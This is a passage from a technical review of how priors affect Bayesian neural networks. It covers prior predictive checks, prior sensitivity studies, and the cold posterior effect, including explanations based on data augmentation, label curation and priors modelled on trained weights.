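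Tran and colleagues also concede that using a Gaussian process as the target is a heuristic, with no theory showing that it is the best choice. A kernel that compares images pixel by pixel is hard to defend for photographs. Learning the prior from related datasets avoids choosing a target, but those datasets must be available.

### The prior predictive check

A much cheaper way to connect weights with functions is to draw some weights from the prior and look at what the network does with them. Statisticians call this a prior predictive check. It needs no training and takes minutes:

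1. Write down what would be absurd before seeing any labels, such as a house price of minus ten million or a classifier that calls every photograph a frog.
2. Draw one complete set of weights from the prior and run the network on a few hundred real inputs.
3. For regression, plot the outputs. For classification, record the share of inputs that falls in each class and the typical confidence.
4. Repeat with 20 or so draws and look at each separately.
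5. If most draws are absurd, change the scale, family or structure of the prior and start again.

For example, a regression network might have one hidden layer of 100 ReLU units, no biases and a prior variance of 1 on every weight. At an input of norm 1, its outputs then have a prior standard deviation of $\sqrt{100 \times 1/2} \approx 7$. If the targets are standardised to have a standard deviation of 1, this prior puts most of its probability on values that the targets almost never take. Lowering the prior variance of the output layer's weights to 0.02 reduces the outputs' standard deviation to 1.

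In classification, the fault is easy to miss if one checks only the average over prior draws. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) drew weights for a 20-layer network from a standard Gaussian prior and ran the network on the CIFAR-10 training images. With any one draw, the network put nearly all the images in the same one or few of the ten classes. Averaged over 100 draws, the class probabilities looked close to uniform, because each draw favoured different classes. Tran and colleagues found the same with LeNet-5 on MNIST, for both the standard Gaussian and the hierarchical prior. After they matched the priors to a Gaussian process, single draws spread the images over all the classes.

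This happens because ReLU features are never negative, so they have a large part that all images share. Suppose there are 500 features, each averaging 1 and varying by about 0.1 from image to image, and the output weights have a prior variance of 1. Each class's logit is then the sum of an offset shared by all images, with a standard deviation of 22, and an image-dependent part, with a standard deviation of 2.2. Among ten classes, the highest offset exceeds the second highest by 12 on average. The image-dependent parts change that gap by only about 3, so the network usually predicts the same class for almost every image and gives it a probability above 99.99%.

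Dividing the prior variance by the width shrinks both parts equally. In this example, the most probable class would then have a probability of about 30% instead of 100%, but it would still be the same class for most images. Wenzel and colleagues repeated their check on the 20-layer network with He scaling and got results similar to their earlier ones, so even this improvement did not appear there.

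Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, argue that a prior over weights has meaning only in combination with the architecture, and that the architecture already supplies good assumptions. When they drew weights for an untrained LeNet-5 from Gaussian priors, its outputs were more strongly correlated for two images of the same digit than for images of different digits. They also cite an experiment in which passing CIFAR-10 images through a random, untrained convolutional network raised the accuracy of a simple classifier from 54% to 71%.

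The one-class fault is probably less serious than it looks, since there are only ten offsets and a few hundred labelled images would be enough to estimate them. The check can also miss a fault that the data will never correct. In the two-weight model, a check on inputs $(1, 0)$ gives the same result whatever the prior variance of $w_2$. Likewise, MNIST images with black borders give no information about the weights attached to the border. A second check is therefore worth running on inputs unlike the training set, such as noisy or brightened images, to see how far the outputs move.

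Wilson and Izmailov also measured how the prior scale affects predictions on CIFAR-10. Performance was close to its best for scales between 0.01 and 0.1, and wider priors made little further difference. Their inference method, SWAG, fits a Gaussian to the weights that ordinary training passes through in its last stages. As Izmailov and colleagues later pointed out, weight decay has by then pulled the weights close to zero along unused directions, so SWAG gives those directions little variance whatever the prior. A method that samples the posterior more faithfully could be far more sensitive to the prior scale.

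## Testing how much the results depend on the prior

A network's sensitivity to its prior depends on the data, the architecture and the inference method, so published results are only a rough guide for a new model. In one set of experiments, the choice of prior changed the rate of confident mistakes on unfamiliar inputs more than fortyfold. In another, the uncertainty estimates barely changed as the prior scale increased from 0.01 to 1,000. Measuring a new model's sensitivity requires retraining it with different priors and comparing the results.

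### The basic check

1. Fix the architecture, the data split, the inference method and the training budget.
2. Vary the prior scale over at least two orders of magnitude around the default, in steps of about a factor of three.
3. Return to the default scale and vary the family, giving each family the same spread.
4. Vary the mean, if there is a plausible alternative to zero, such as the weights of a network trained on related data.
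5. Repeat every setting with at least five random seeds.
6. For each run, record accuracy, a calibration measure and the AUROC on out-of-distribution inputs.
7. For each measure, report the spread across priors next to the spread across seeds.

With five scales, three further families and one alternative mean, this comes to nine priors and 45 training runs.

It's easy to break the first rule without noticing. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) trained one Bayesian network on 5,000 MNIST digits, using a mixture of two Gaussians as the prior. They trained another on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using a prior centred on weights from a network pretrained on ImageNet. They then used epistemic uncertainty to detect out-of-distribution images, with an AUROC between 0.93 and 0.995 for the digits and between 0.56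 and 0.79 for CIFAR-10. The images and the architecture changed along with the prior, so this comparison can't show whether the pretrained prior caused the drop.

Comparing families also requires matching their scales, because a scale parameter of 1 gives different spreads in different families. A Laplace distribution with scale 1 has a standard deviation of 1.41, so it needs a scale of 0.71 to match a standard Gaussian. The Cauchy has no standard deviation. One option is to match the interval around zero that contains half the probability. For a standard Gaussian, this interval extends 0.67 on either side of zero, which corresponds to a Cauchy scale of 0.67. Without matching, a difference in scale could be mistaken for an effect of the family.

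A difference in accuracy between two priors is only informative if it is large compared with the variation between random seeds. If accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points, the difference between two five-seed averages has a standard error of 0.25 points, so a prior that scores 0.3 points higher may not actually be better.

The modeller needs to report each measure separately because changing the prior can affect them very differently. If it does, the modeller also has to choose the prior using the measure that matters for the application. For detecting unknowns, this means setting aside some classes to serve as unknowns when choosing the prior, and different classes for the final test. Testing on the same classes used to choose the prior would overstate how well the model detects unknowns.

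Small models can be checked with less computation. In *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*, Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2021) raise the prior to a power $\alpha$ close to 1 and reweight the existing posterior draws to estimate the new posterior without retraining. For a Gaussian prior, this divides the prior variance by $\alpha$. They also raise the likelihood to a power, as a separate test. If the posterior for a quantity changes when the prior is scaled but not when the likelihood is, the data carry little information about that quantity. If it changes in both tests, the prior and the data may conflict.

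The reweighting fails for a large network. If a million weights mostly follow their prior, then even with $\alpha = 1.01$ the logarithm of the reweighting factor has a standard deviation of about 7 across draws, so a few draws dominate the estimate. For 500 weights the standard deviation is 0.16, which makes the method practical for a small Bayesian output layer.

### Why changing one setting at a time can mislead

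The basic check changes one setting at a time from a default, so its results depend on the default. For example, in a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases, the prior scales of the two layers affect the prior over functions only through their product. Suppose that the ideal product is 1 and the test error exceeds its minimum by $(x_1 + x_2)^2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the base-10 logarithms of the scales.

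Sweeping the first scale from 0.1 to 10 with the second fixed at 1 gives a best value of 1 and an excess error of at most 1. With the second fixed at 10, the same sweep gives a best value of 0.1 and an excess error of up to 4. Each result is correct for that default value of the second scale, but neither sweep shows that only the product of the two scales matters.

Changing one setting at a time misses a larger share of the possible combinations as the number of settings grows. In *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) picture the possible settings as a cube, with the default at its centre. Changing one setting at a time only reaches points inside the sphere that touches the cube's faces. This sphere fills about half of the cube in three dimensions, but only 0.25% in ten. They add that people keep using the method partly because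 its results are easy to interpret, since any difference must come from the one setting that changed.

The alternative is to vary all the settings together, which a Latin hypercube design does efficiently. It divides each setting's range into as many slices as there are runs and uses each slice once, so even a modest number of runs covers every range evenly. When this takes too much compute, it helps to retune the learning rate for every prior, with the same small search each time. Otherwise, the comparison favours whichever prior suits the default learning rate.

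### Four priors and classes the network had never seen

Silvestro and Andermann (2020), in *Prior choice affects ability of Bayesian neural networks to identify unknowns*, ran an early direct test of the prior's effect. They compared four priors:

- a uniform distribution between −5 and 5
- a standard Gaussian
- a Cauchy with scale 1, cut off at −5 and 5
- a Laplace with scale 1

They left some classes out of the training data, then tested whether the network would confidently classify examples of those classes anyway.

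The experiment used four small datasets. The first has chemical measurements of 178 Italian wines from three classes, one of which was held out. The second has 6,600 influenza A viruses of 11 subtypes. Each virus has 128 features, the frequencies of all 64 three-letter sequences in each of two genes. The third is synthetic, with 20 classes that overlap heavily, and the fourth has 1,000 MNIST digits. For each of the last three datasets, the experiment was repeated ten times, each time training on a different random selection of about half the classes.

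The networks had two hidden layers with 5 to 20 units each. Silvestro and Andermann sampled the posterior with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo that proposes random changes to the weights and accepts or rejects them without using gradients. The algorithm needs very many steps, and they ran 100 million for each network. They made predictions with 5,000 of the sampled weight settings.

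A prediction counted as confident if its posterior probability was above 95%. For a held-out class, every confident prediction is a false positive. The table also includes a network with Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random units at prediction time and averages the results.

| | Uniform | Gaussian | Cauchy | Laplace | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza: accuracy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |
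| Influenza: confident and correct | 98.9% | 99.7% | 99.4% | 99.5% | 97.7% |
| Influenza: false positives on unknowns | 1.4% | 4.0% | 0.2% | <0.1% | 33.2% |
| Synthetic: accuracy | 86.3% | 89.5% | 88.3% | 89.0% | 85.6% |
| Synthetic: confident and correct | 59.8% | 60.0% | 56.4% | 57.5% | 68.1% |
| Synthetic: false positives on unknowns | 22.8% | 15.2% | 13.3% | 14.8% | 62.6% |
| MNIST: accuracy | 91.4% | 93.1% | 92.3% | 92.4% | 75.7% |
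| MNIST: confident and correct | 53.5% | 49.0% | 50.1% | 49.9% | 30.6% |
| MNIST: false positives on unknowns | 9.8% | 4.7% | 5.7% | 6.1% | 30.3% |

The prior had little effect on accuracy. Silvestro and Andermann describe the variation on the synthetic data and MNIST as 3–4%, although the accuracies they report differ by 3.2 and 1.7 percentage points, respectively. False positives on unknown classes varied much more, about twofold on these two datasets and more than 40-fold on the viruses. The Laplace prior gave the fewest false positives on the viruses, the Cauchy on the synthetic data and the Gaussian on MNIST.

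On the wine dataset, accuracy was 100% under every prior, and the false-positive rate ranged from 4.2% to 8.3%. But the held-out class has only 48 wines, so that range is the difference between two and four false positives. This was also the only dataset without repeated splits, so it is weak evidence for any difference between the priors.

Silvestro and Andermann also report that the priors ranked differently on familiar classes than on unknown ones, most clearly for the viruses. On the familiar virus classes, all four priors reached 100% accuracy, and their rates of confident and correct predictions were within a percentage point of each other. A user could not have foreseen from these results that the Gaussian prior would produce 4% false positives on unknown classes.

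The evidence from the other two datasets is more mixed. On MNIST, the uniform prior gave the most confident correct answers and the most false positives, while the Gaussian gave the fewest of both. Part of this is a difference in overall confidence, which moves both rates in the same direction when the threshold is fixed at 95%. AUROC would have avoided this problem because it doesn't depend on a threshold. The uniform prior had the lowest accuracy and the most false positives on both datasets, so accuracy was also somewhat informative.

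The priors also differed in spread, with standard deviations of 2.9 for the uniform, 1.6 for the truncated Cauchy, 1.4 for the Laplace and 1 for the Gaussian. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the effect came from the family and how much from the scale. Scale alone is unlikely to explain the effect, though, because the widest prior did worst on the synthetic data and MNIST but the narrowest did worst on the viruses.

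All four priors had far fewer false positives than dropout, which confidently classified 30% to 63% of the unknown examples. On MNIST this was partly because dropout worked badly in such a small network. The same network without dropout was 88.2% accurate.

### Bayes factors for uneven class priors

A prior on the weights implies a prior probability for each class, and Silvestro and Andermann found that these were uneven. If a network already favoured a class before seeing any data, a high posterior probability for that class is less impressive. Their remedy is the Bayes factor, which divides the posterior odds of a class by its prior odds:

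$$\text{BF} = \frac{P(k \mid D)}{1 - P(k \mid D)} \bigg/ \frac{P(k)}{1 - P(k)}.$$

To estimate $P(k)$, they ran the same sampler without the likelihood and counted how often the resulting networks predicted class $k$ for the input. They classed support as very strong if the Bayes factor was above 150.

In their example, a network gives a class a posterior probability of 0.93, which is odds of 13.3. If there are five classes with equal prior probabilities of 0.20, the prior odds are 0.25 and the Bayes factor is 53, below the threshold. If the class instead has a prior probability of 0.05, the Bayes factor is 252. The same posterior probability then counts as very strong support, because the data raised the odds from a lower starting value.

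The Bayes factor reduced false positives on three of the four datasets. With the Gaussian prior, the rate on unknown classes fell from 6.3% to zero for the wines, from 4.0% to 1.9% for the viruses and from 4.7% to 2.5% for MNIST. On the synthetic data it rose from 15.2% to 16.4%.

A stricter threshold would explain this pattern without any correction for uneven priors. With equal class priors, a Bayes factor of 150 corresponds to a posterior probability of 99.3% for two classes, 97.4% for five and 94.3% for ten. The wine networks had two classes and the virus and MNIST networks had five, so for them the new rule was stricter than the old threshold of 95%. The networks for the synthetic data had ten classes, so the new rule was slightly looser for them. Confident correct answers on MNIST also fell from 49.0% to 39.4%, as one would expect from a stricter rule.

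There is another reason to doubt that the correction itself helped. If all output units have the same independent prior, swapping two classes leaves the prior unchanged, so every class has the same average probability given enough draws. The uneven probabilities probably came from too few independent draws. The Bayes factor makes more sense when the prior treats the classes differently, for example because it is centred on pretrained weights.

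### Interactions with the learning rate and other settings

Koermer and Klein (2025), in *The Sensitivity of Variational Bayesian Neural Network Performance to Hyperparameters*, varied seven settings at once, using a Latin hypercube to choose 750 combinations. They generated data by adding noise to two simple functions, a cubic in one input and a quadratic in two. They fitted networks with one hidden layer of tanh units by mean-field variational inference. For each function, they trained 750 networks with the usual KL objective and 750 with an objective based on the Rényi divergence, a generalisation of KL. They measured the root mean squared error (RMSE) of the average prediction and the interval score on test points from the same region as the training data.

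They then fitted a statistical model that predicts the score $f$ from the settings $\omega$, and used it to calculate two indices for each setting $\omega_j$. With $\omega_{-j}$ standing for all the other settings, these are

$$S_j = \frac{\operatorname{Var}\left(\mathbb{E}[f \mid \omega_j]\right)}{\operatorname{Var}(f)}, \qquad T_j = 1 - \frac{\operatorname{Var}\left(\mathbb{E}[f \mid \omega_{-j}]\right)}{\operatorname{Var}(f)}.$$

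The first-order index $S_j$ is the share of the variance in scores that would disappear, on average, if one fixed setting $j$ alone. The total index $T_j$ is the share that would remain, on average, if one fixed all the other settings. It includes every interaction involving setting $j$, so the total indices can add up to more than 1.

In the example with two layer scales, if $x_1$ and $x_2$ vary uniformly between −1 and 1, each scale has a first-order index of 1/7 and a total index of 6/7. Each scale looks unimportant when its effect is averaged over the other, but it has a large effect at any fixed value of the other.

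The results for the KL objective follow the same pattern. Each cell gives the first-order index and then the total index.

| Setting | Range | RMSE, one input | RMSE, two inputs | Interval score, one input | Interval score, two inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.0005–0.5 | 0.23, 0.69 | 0.13, 0.81 | 0.19, 0.74 | 0.12, 0.76 |
| Prior scale | 0.32–3.2 | 0.01, 0.36 | 0.05, 0.61 | 0.03, 0.47 | 0.04, 0.40 |
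| Prior mean | −2 to 2 | 0.01, 0.26 | 0.00, 0.42 | 0.01, 0.25 | 0.01, 0.37 |
| Multiplier on the KL term | 0.1–10 | 0.09, 0.39 | 0.01, 0.46 | 0.04, 0.29 | 0.01, 0.18 |
| Training steps | 2,000–20,000 | 0.08, 0.42 | 0.04, 0.56 | 0.06, 0.45 | 0.05, 0.41 |
| Hidden units | 2–100 | 0.04, 0.36 | 0.03, 0.51 | 0.04, 0.35 | 0.04, 0.44 |
| Weight draws per step | 1–25 | 0.03, 0.30 | 0.02, 0.46 | 0.02, 0.27 | 0.01, 0.23 |

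The prior scale alone explained at most 5% of the variance, but its total index was between 0.36 and 0.61. The learning rate had the largest indices in every column. Together, the first-order indices account for 28% to 49% of the variance, and interactions account for the rest. Under the Rényi objective, the prior scale had a first-order index of at most 0.01 and a total index between 0.30 and 0.67.

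Three individual networks for the one-input function show what such an interaction looks like.

| | Prior scale | KL multiplier | Learning rate | Training steps | RMSE | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest RMSE | 1.67 | 0.16 | 0.0075 | 17,030 | 0.19 | 0.83 |
| Best interval score | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.0226 | 10,821 | 0.20 | 0.81 |
| Worst interval score | 1.70 | 4.36 | 0.0006 | 2,611 | 1.39 | 30.31 |

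The first and last networks have almost the same prior scale but very different results. The first two perform about equally well, although their prior scales differ by more than a factor of two.

The indices depend on the range over which each hyperparameter is varied. The learning rate varied by a factor of 1,000 and the prior scale by only a factor of 10, which partly explains why the learning rate looks more important. Varying the prior scale by a factor of 1,000 too could easily have given it a larger share.

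Failed training runs also count towards the variance. The outputs were standardised, so a network that always predicted the mean would have an RMSE of about 1, but the worst networks had RMSEs of 2.56 under the KL objective and 137 under the Rényi objective. The indices therefore mainly reflect which settings make training fail. A modeller who has already found a good learning rate might find that the prior scale has a much smaller effect, or that different settings matter.

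Some of the interaction probably arises because Koermer and Klein gave every weight the same prior scale whether the network had 2 hidden units or 100. With 50 times as many units, the same scale on the output weights implies outputs about seven times as large, so the best scale has to depend on the width. Dividing the prior variance by the width, as Neal proposed, would remove that dependence.

On average, a prior scale near 1 was best for the one-input function, while the smallest scale tested was best for the two-input function. The smallest multiplier on the KL term, 0.1, was best on average in all cases. Koermer and Klein suggest lowering this multiplier to limit the damage from a bad prior, but the result is then no longer the posterior for the stated model. A multiplier of 0.1 is equivalent to counting every training example ten times, which also makes the posterior narrower.

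They advise tuning the learning rate, the number of steps and the architecture first, since these matter most, and checking more than one measure. They also recommend random search or Bayesian optimisation instead of grid search. Bayesian optimisation uses earlier runs to choose the next settings.

### An almost flat curve in particle physics

Butter, Diefenbacher and colleagues found almost no effect of the prior scale in *Know What You Don't Flow* (August 2026), a paper on neural networks that simulate particle collisions at the Large Hadron Collider. The networks are normalizing flows, which turn simple random numbers into realistic data through a series of invertible steps and can therefore also calculate the probability density of any data point. A Bayesian version gives an uncertainty for that density.

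Their test used a toy problem with a known answer, the density $p(x_1, x_2) = 2x_1$ on the unit square. The network had about 21,000 trainable parameters and, by default, 300,000 training points. Butter and colleagues fitted a Gaussian for each weight by variational inference, with prior scales of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. They then calculated the uncertainty on a grid of 250,000 points covering the square. Both the uncertainty itself and its ratio to the density stayed approximately flat over the whole range. (They call this six orders of magnitude, but it is five.)

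This sanity check, reported in an appendix, was meant to confirm that the prior did not dominate this model's uncertainty, and it does. It tests only changes to the scale of a zero-mean Gaussian prior. It measures how large the uncertainty was, but not how accurate the predicted density was or how often the true density fell inside the stated range.

Butter and colleagues' results on simulated top-quark collisions suggest that the curve would not stay flat with less data. They trained two networks, with 6.4 million and 1.3 million parameters, on between 2,500 and 2.4 million events. With few events, the larger network gave larger uncertainties. They attribute this to weights that the data barely constrain, because variational inference moves the posterior widths of those weights towards the prior scale.

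### What could explain the difference

The amount of data is the simplest candidate. The table shows the posterior standard deviation of $w$ under three prior scales for the earlier one-weight model, $y = wx$, with all observations at $x = 1$.

| Prior scale | No observations | 100 observations | 300,000 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00995 | 0.00180 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.0995 | 0.00183 |
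| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.00183 |

With 300,000 observations, changing the prior scale by a factor of 100,000 changes the uncertainty by less than 2%. With 100 observations, a prior scale of 0.01 reduces the uncertainty tenfold, although scales of 1 and above still give nearly the same result. Butter and colleagues had about 14 training points per parameter. Silvestro and Andermann's MNIST networks had almost 4,000 weights and were trained on about 500 images. Koermer and Klein do not report the size of their training sets, so their study can't be compared with the others on this measure.

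The prior's effect also depends on where the test inputs are, because weights that don't affect the training predictions keep their prior distribution even when the dataset is large. Butter and colleagues tested their flow only inside the square that the training points covered, where such weights have little effect on the output. Silvestro and Andermann tested on classes that the network had never seen, and the prior mattered most there. A flat curve inside the training region therefore doesn't show that the prior has little effect on out-of-distribution inputs.

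Koermer and Klein also tested inside the training region, so the location of the test points cannot explain their result. Their prior scale mattered through its interactions with other settings, while Butter and colleagues kept those settings fixed at values that already worked, so the two findings are compatible. Koermer and Klein's two best networks also performed almost equally well at prior scales of 0.71 and 1.67.

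The inference method can also determine how much the prior matters. In *Bayesian Neural Networks With Maximum Mean Discrepancy Regularization*, Pomponi, Scardapane and Uncini (2020) trained networks on CIFAR-10 using variational inference, with either the usual KL divergence or the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) as the penalty for moving away from the prior. MMD measures how similar weights sampled from the posterior are to weights sampled from the prior. The table gives the accuracies for the same posterior family under both penalties.

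| Prior | KL penalty | MMD penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, scale 1 | 66.3% | 75.4% |
| Gaussian, scale 0.1 | 33.3% | 74.6% |
| Gaussian, scale 0.01 | did not converge | 75.5% |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 52.8% | 75.5% |
| Laplace, scale 0.1 | 12.1% | 74.9% |
| Laplace, scale 0.01 | did not converge | 75.6% |

(They also list eight uniform and mixture priors, but all eight have exactly the same accuracy under the KL penalty, 66.23%, which looks like a copying error.)

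The KL penalty adds up over the weights and has no upper limit. With a Gaussian prior of scale 0.01, a weight of 0.1 adds 50 to the penalty, so 100,000 such weights add 5 million. Going from random guessing to perfect confidence on all 50,000 training labels improves the log-likelihood by only 115,000. The network can then achieve a better training objective by keeping its weights near zero than by learning the labels. The MMD penalty has a fixed upper limit however many weights there are, so it cannot outweigh the data like this. The results are therefore robust to a bad prior, but a good prior would also have little influence.

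Other results also depend on the method. Using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, Izmailov and colleagues found that accuracy suffered when the prior variance was too small but was good over a wide range of larger values. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) found that the prior family mattered much less than the choice among several less compute-intensive inference methods.

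With mean-field variational inference, the fitted standard deviations of the weights are a quick way to interpret a flat curve. A weight that the data do not constrain should end up with a standard deviation equal to the prior scale. If many weights do this and the predictions don't change, those weights don't affect predictions on the inputs tested. The next step is then to try inputs unlike the training data. If almost none of the standard deviations follow the prior scale, either the data constrain nearly all the weights or training stopped too early. Training for longer, or starting from different standard deviations, would distinguish the two.

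## Telling a poor prior from poor inference

A Bayesian neural network may predict badly because of its prior, its likelihood or the approximation to its posterior. Trying other priors doesn't identify the cause, because a new prior can compensate for an error in the likelihood or the approximation. Most research on separating these causes relies on varying one number, the posterior temperature.

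### Posterior temperature

A temperature $T$ sharpens or flattens the whole posterior by raising it to a power:

$$p_T(w \mid D) \propto \left[\,p(D \mid w)\, p(w)\,\right]^{1/T}.$$

A temperature of $T = 1$ gives the ordinary posterior, a lower temperature gives a cold posterior, and a higher one gives a warm posterior. As $T$ approaches zero, the posterior concentrates on the most probable weights, and the Bayesian network becomes an ordinary trained network.

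The alternative is to temper the likelihood alone:

$$p(D \mid w)^{1/T}\, p(w).$$

This counts every training example $1/T$ times and leaves the prior unchanged. Variational inference with a multiplier on the KL term approximates this second distribution, with $T$ equal to the multiplier. The one-weight model from earlier, with a prior scale of 1 and four observations averaging 2, illustrates the difference.

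| Temperature | Whole posterior: mean, standard deviation | Likelihood only: mean, standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.60, 0.45 | 1.60, 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 1.60, 0.14 | 1.95, 0.16 |
| 0.01 | 1.60, 0.04 | 2.00, 0.05 |

Cooling the whole posterior only narrows it, whereas tempering the likelihood also moves the mean towards the data, because it weakens the prior. For a Gaussian prior with variance $\gamma^2$, cooling the whole posterior to $T$ gives the same result as tempering the likelihood to $T$ with a prior variance of $T\gamma^2$. So if tempering the likelihood improves predictions, the original prior may have been too narrow.

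(Temperature scaling, which divides a trained classifier's logits by a fitted number, is a different operation and doesn't touch the posterior.)

If the prior and likelihood are right and the inference is exact, no other temperature gives better predictions than $T = 1$ on average. Better predictions from a cold posterior therefore mean that at least one of these assumptions is false, but they don't show which.

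### The cold posterior effect

Wenzel and colleagues drew attention to this problem in 2020 and named it the cold posterior effect. They gave a 20-layer ResNet, an image classifier with shortcut connections between layers, a standard Gaussian prior and sampled its posterior on CIFAR-10. They used a form of stochastic-gradient MCMC, which computes gradients from small batches of data and adds random noise to each step. At $T = 1$ the Bayesian network predicted worse than a single network trained in the ordinary way. Below $T = 0.1$ its accuracy and NLL were much better, and even at $T = 0.0001$ it beat the single network. A second network, which classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, did best at temperatures between about 0.01 and 0.2.

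Many researchers had already been using cold posteriors. Wenzel and colleagues listed four papers whose samplers ran at temperatures from 0.2 to below 0.001, one of them because of a programming mistake. Papers on variational inference had used KL multipliers as low as 0.00001. Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published work in which a deep Bayesian network performed well at $T = 1$.

Wenzel and colleagues suspected the prior, partly because single draws from it assigned nearly all images to the same few classes. Larger networks also needed lower temperatures, which would make sense if the prior's faults grow with the number of weights. But lower temperatures helped at every prior variance they tried. They also shrank the training set, which should make a bad prior more harmful. The text network deteriorated quickly at $T = 1$, as expected, but the image network deteriorated less than it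 did with ordinary training. They called these results inconclusive.

### Data with a known answer

To test the inference separately, one can draw a set of weights from the prior, use that network to label some inputs, and run inference on these synthetic data with the same prior and architecture. The prior and likelihood are then correct by construction, so $T = 1$ must be best on average over repeated draws. If a cold posterior still predicts better, the problem is in the inference.

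Wenzel and colleagues did this with small networks of one to three layers with ten hidden units each. Their sampler agreed closely with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), and both did best at $T = 1$.

The evidence for the 20-layer network is less direct. The sampler passed two checks that compare quantities from its simulated motion with their theoretical values. Cold posteriors still performed better at every batch size from 32 to 256, so noise from small batches alone could not explain the effect. These results make a gross sampling error unlikely, but a sampler can pass such checks while missing whole regions of the posterior.

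### Data augmentation

Image classifiers usually train on randomly altered copies of the images. For CIFAR-10, Wenzel and colleagues flipped images left to right at random, added a four-pixel border and cut out a random square of the original size. That gives 81 positions and two orientations, or 162 versions of each image. The usual likelihood counts these versions as one example. If they were 162 independent examples, the right likelihood would be the usual one at a temperature of $1/162$, or about 0.006. The versions are far from independent, so the appropriate temperature lies between $1/162$ and 1, and nobody has a principled way to calculate it.

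In their HMC study, Izmailov and colleagues tested whether data augmentation was behind the cold posterior effect by switching it off in Wenzel and colleagues' code, and the effect disappeared. Removing batch normalisation, which makes each training example's output depend on the others in its batch, made no significant difference. The two groups also interpreted one of Wenzel and colleagues' experiments differently, in which a ResNet was trained without augmentation or batch normalisation. Wenzel and colleagues concluded, with some hesitation, that the effect remained, but Izmailov and colleagues pointed out that the results at $T = 1$ were close to the best.

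Augmentation is a good explanation for the CIFAR-10 result, but it can't be the only cause, because the text network showed the effect without it. Cheng and colleagues also cite later work by Nabarro and others, in which the effect persisted even when the model handled augmentation in a principled Bayesian way.

Nor does the explanation tell a practitioner to stop augmenting. Without it, HMC reached 89.6% on CIFAR-10 in Izmailov and colleagues' study. Wenzel and colleagues' single ordinary network, with augmentation, reached 92.2%. (The two networks differed slightly, and the HMC study used 40,960 of the 50,000 training images.)

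### Curated labels

Aitchison (2020), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, argued that the likelihood is wrong for another reason. The people who build benchmark datasets tend to leave out ambiguous images. Suppose $S$ people label each image independently and the dataset keeps only images on which they all agree. An image then enters the dataset with label $y$ with probability $p(y \mid x, w)^S$, while the usual likelihood uses $p(y \mid x, w)$. With ten labellers, the correct likelihood term for each image is the usual term raised to the tenth power, which is equivalent to a temperature of 0.1. An image that each labeller would call a cat with probability 0.6 has only a 0.6% chance of entering the dataset as a cat, so an image's presence in the dataset is strong evidence that it is unambiguous.

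This argument supports tempering the likelihood but not sharpening the prior. It also implies that the effect should persist without augmentation, since the labels are equally curated either way. On CIFAR-10 the effect nearly vanished without augmentation, so curation probably contributed little there. It could matter more for datasets with stricter filtering.

### Priors modelled on trained weights

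Wenzel and colleagues tested only Gaussian priors with independent weights. In *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, Fortuin, Ober and colleagues (2021) looked for better priors by measuring the weights of ordinary trained networks. They trained these networks without weight decay so that no Gaussian penalty would shape the weights.

In a fully connected network trained on MNIST, the weights had heavier tails than a Gaussian, and a Laplace distribution described them fairly well. In a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers had heavy tails and the later ones were close to Gaussian. The strongest pattern in convolutional networks was spatial. Each filter is a small grid of weights, here three by three, and neighbouring weights in a grid tended to have similar values. To imitate this, Fortuin and colleagues gave weights in the same filter the prior covariance

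$$\sigma^2 \exp(-d/\lambda),$$

where $d$ is the distance between their positions and $\sigma = \lambda = 1$. Adjacent weights then have a correlation of 0.37, and weights in opposite corners have one of 0.06.

They tested the priors with stochastic-gradient MCMC, running five chains for each setting. The main experiments took about 10,000 GPU hours.

| Network | Heavy-tailed priors | Spatially correlated Gaussian prior |
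|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST and FashionMNIST | Lower error and NLL than a Gaussian in nearly all cases; no cold posterior effect | Not applicable |
| Small convolutional, MNIST and FashionMNIST | Usually worse than a Gaussian; no cold posterior effect | Slightly better than a plain Gaussian; effect about the same |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 with augmentation | Worse performance; smaller effect | Better, especially at low temperatures; effect slightly larger |

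(FashionMNIST has the same format as MNIST but shows items of clothing.)

The results for fully connected networks are the best evidence that a bad prior can cause the cold posterior effect. Changing the prior improved predictions at $T = 1$ and removed the advantage of cooling. But lower error and NLL did not guarantee better uncertainty estimates. The heavy-tailed priors worsened calibration on MNIST. On FashionMNIST, they improved calibration but were worse at detecting out-of-distribution images.

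In the convolutional networks, the size of the cold posterior effect is a poor guide to the quality of the prior. On the two simpler datasets, all the priors performed about equally well at $T = 1$. Cooling improved the Gaussian results but worsened the heavy-tailed ones, so the heavy-tailed priors showed no cold posterior effect. On CIFAR-10, the correlated prior made the effect larger because it improved predictions most at low temperatures. A modeller should compare the scores at each temperature, not just the gap between them.

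Fortuin and colleagues also found that the effect almost disappeared when the ResNets were trained without data augmentation. On small regression datasets, $T = 1$ was best throughout and the priors performed similarly, although those chains had not converged.

### What near-exact sampling found

HMC removes most of the doubt about inference, but it takes a great deal of computation. Izmailov and colleagues found that HMC at $T = 1$ beat both ordinary training and a deep ensemble on clean CIFAR-10 images. On the film reviews, they tried temperatures from 0.03 to 10, and $T = 1$ gave the best accuracy and log-likelihood, though slightly colder posteriors had a lower ECE.

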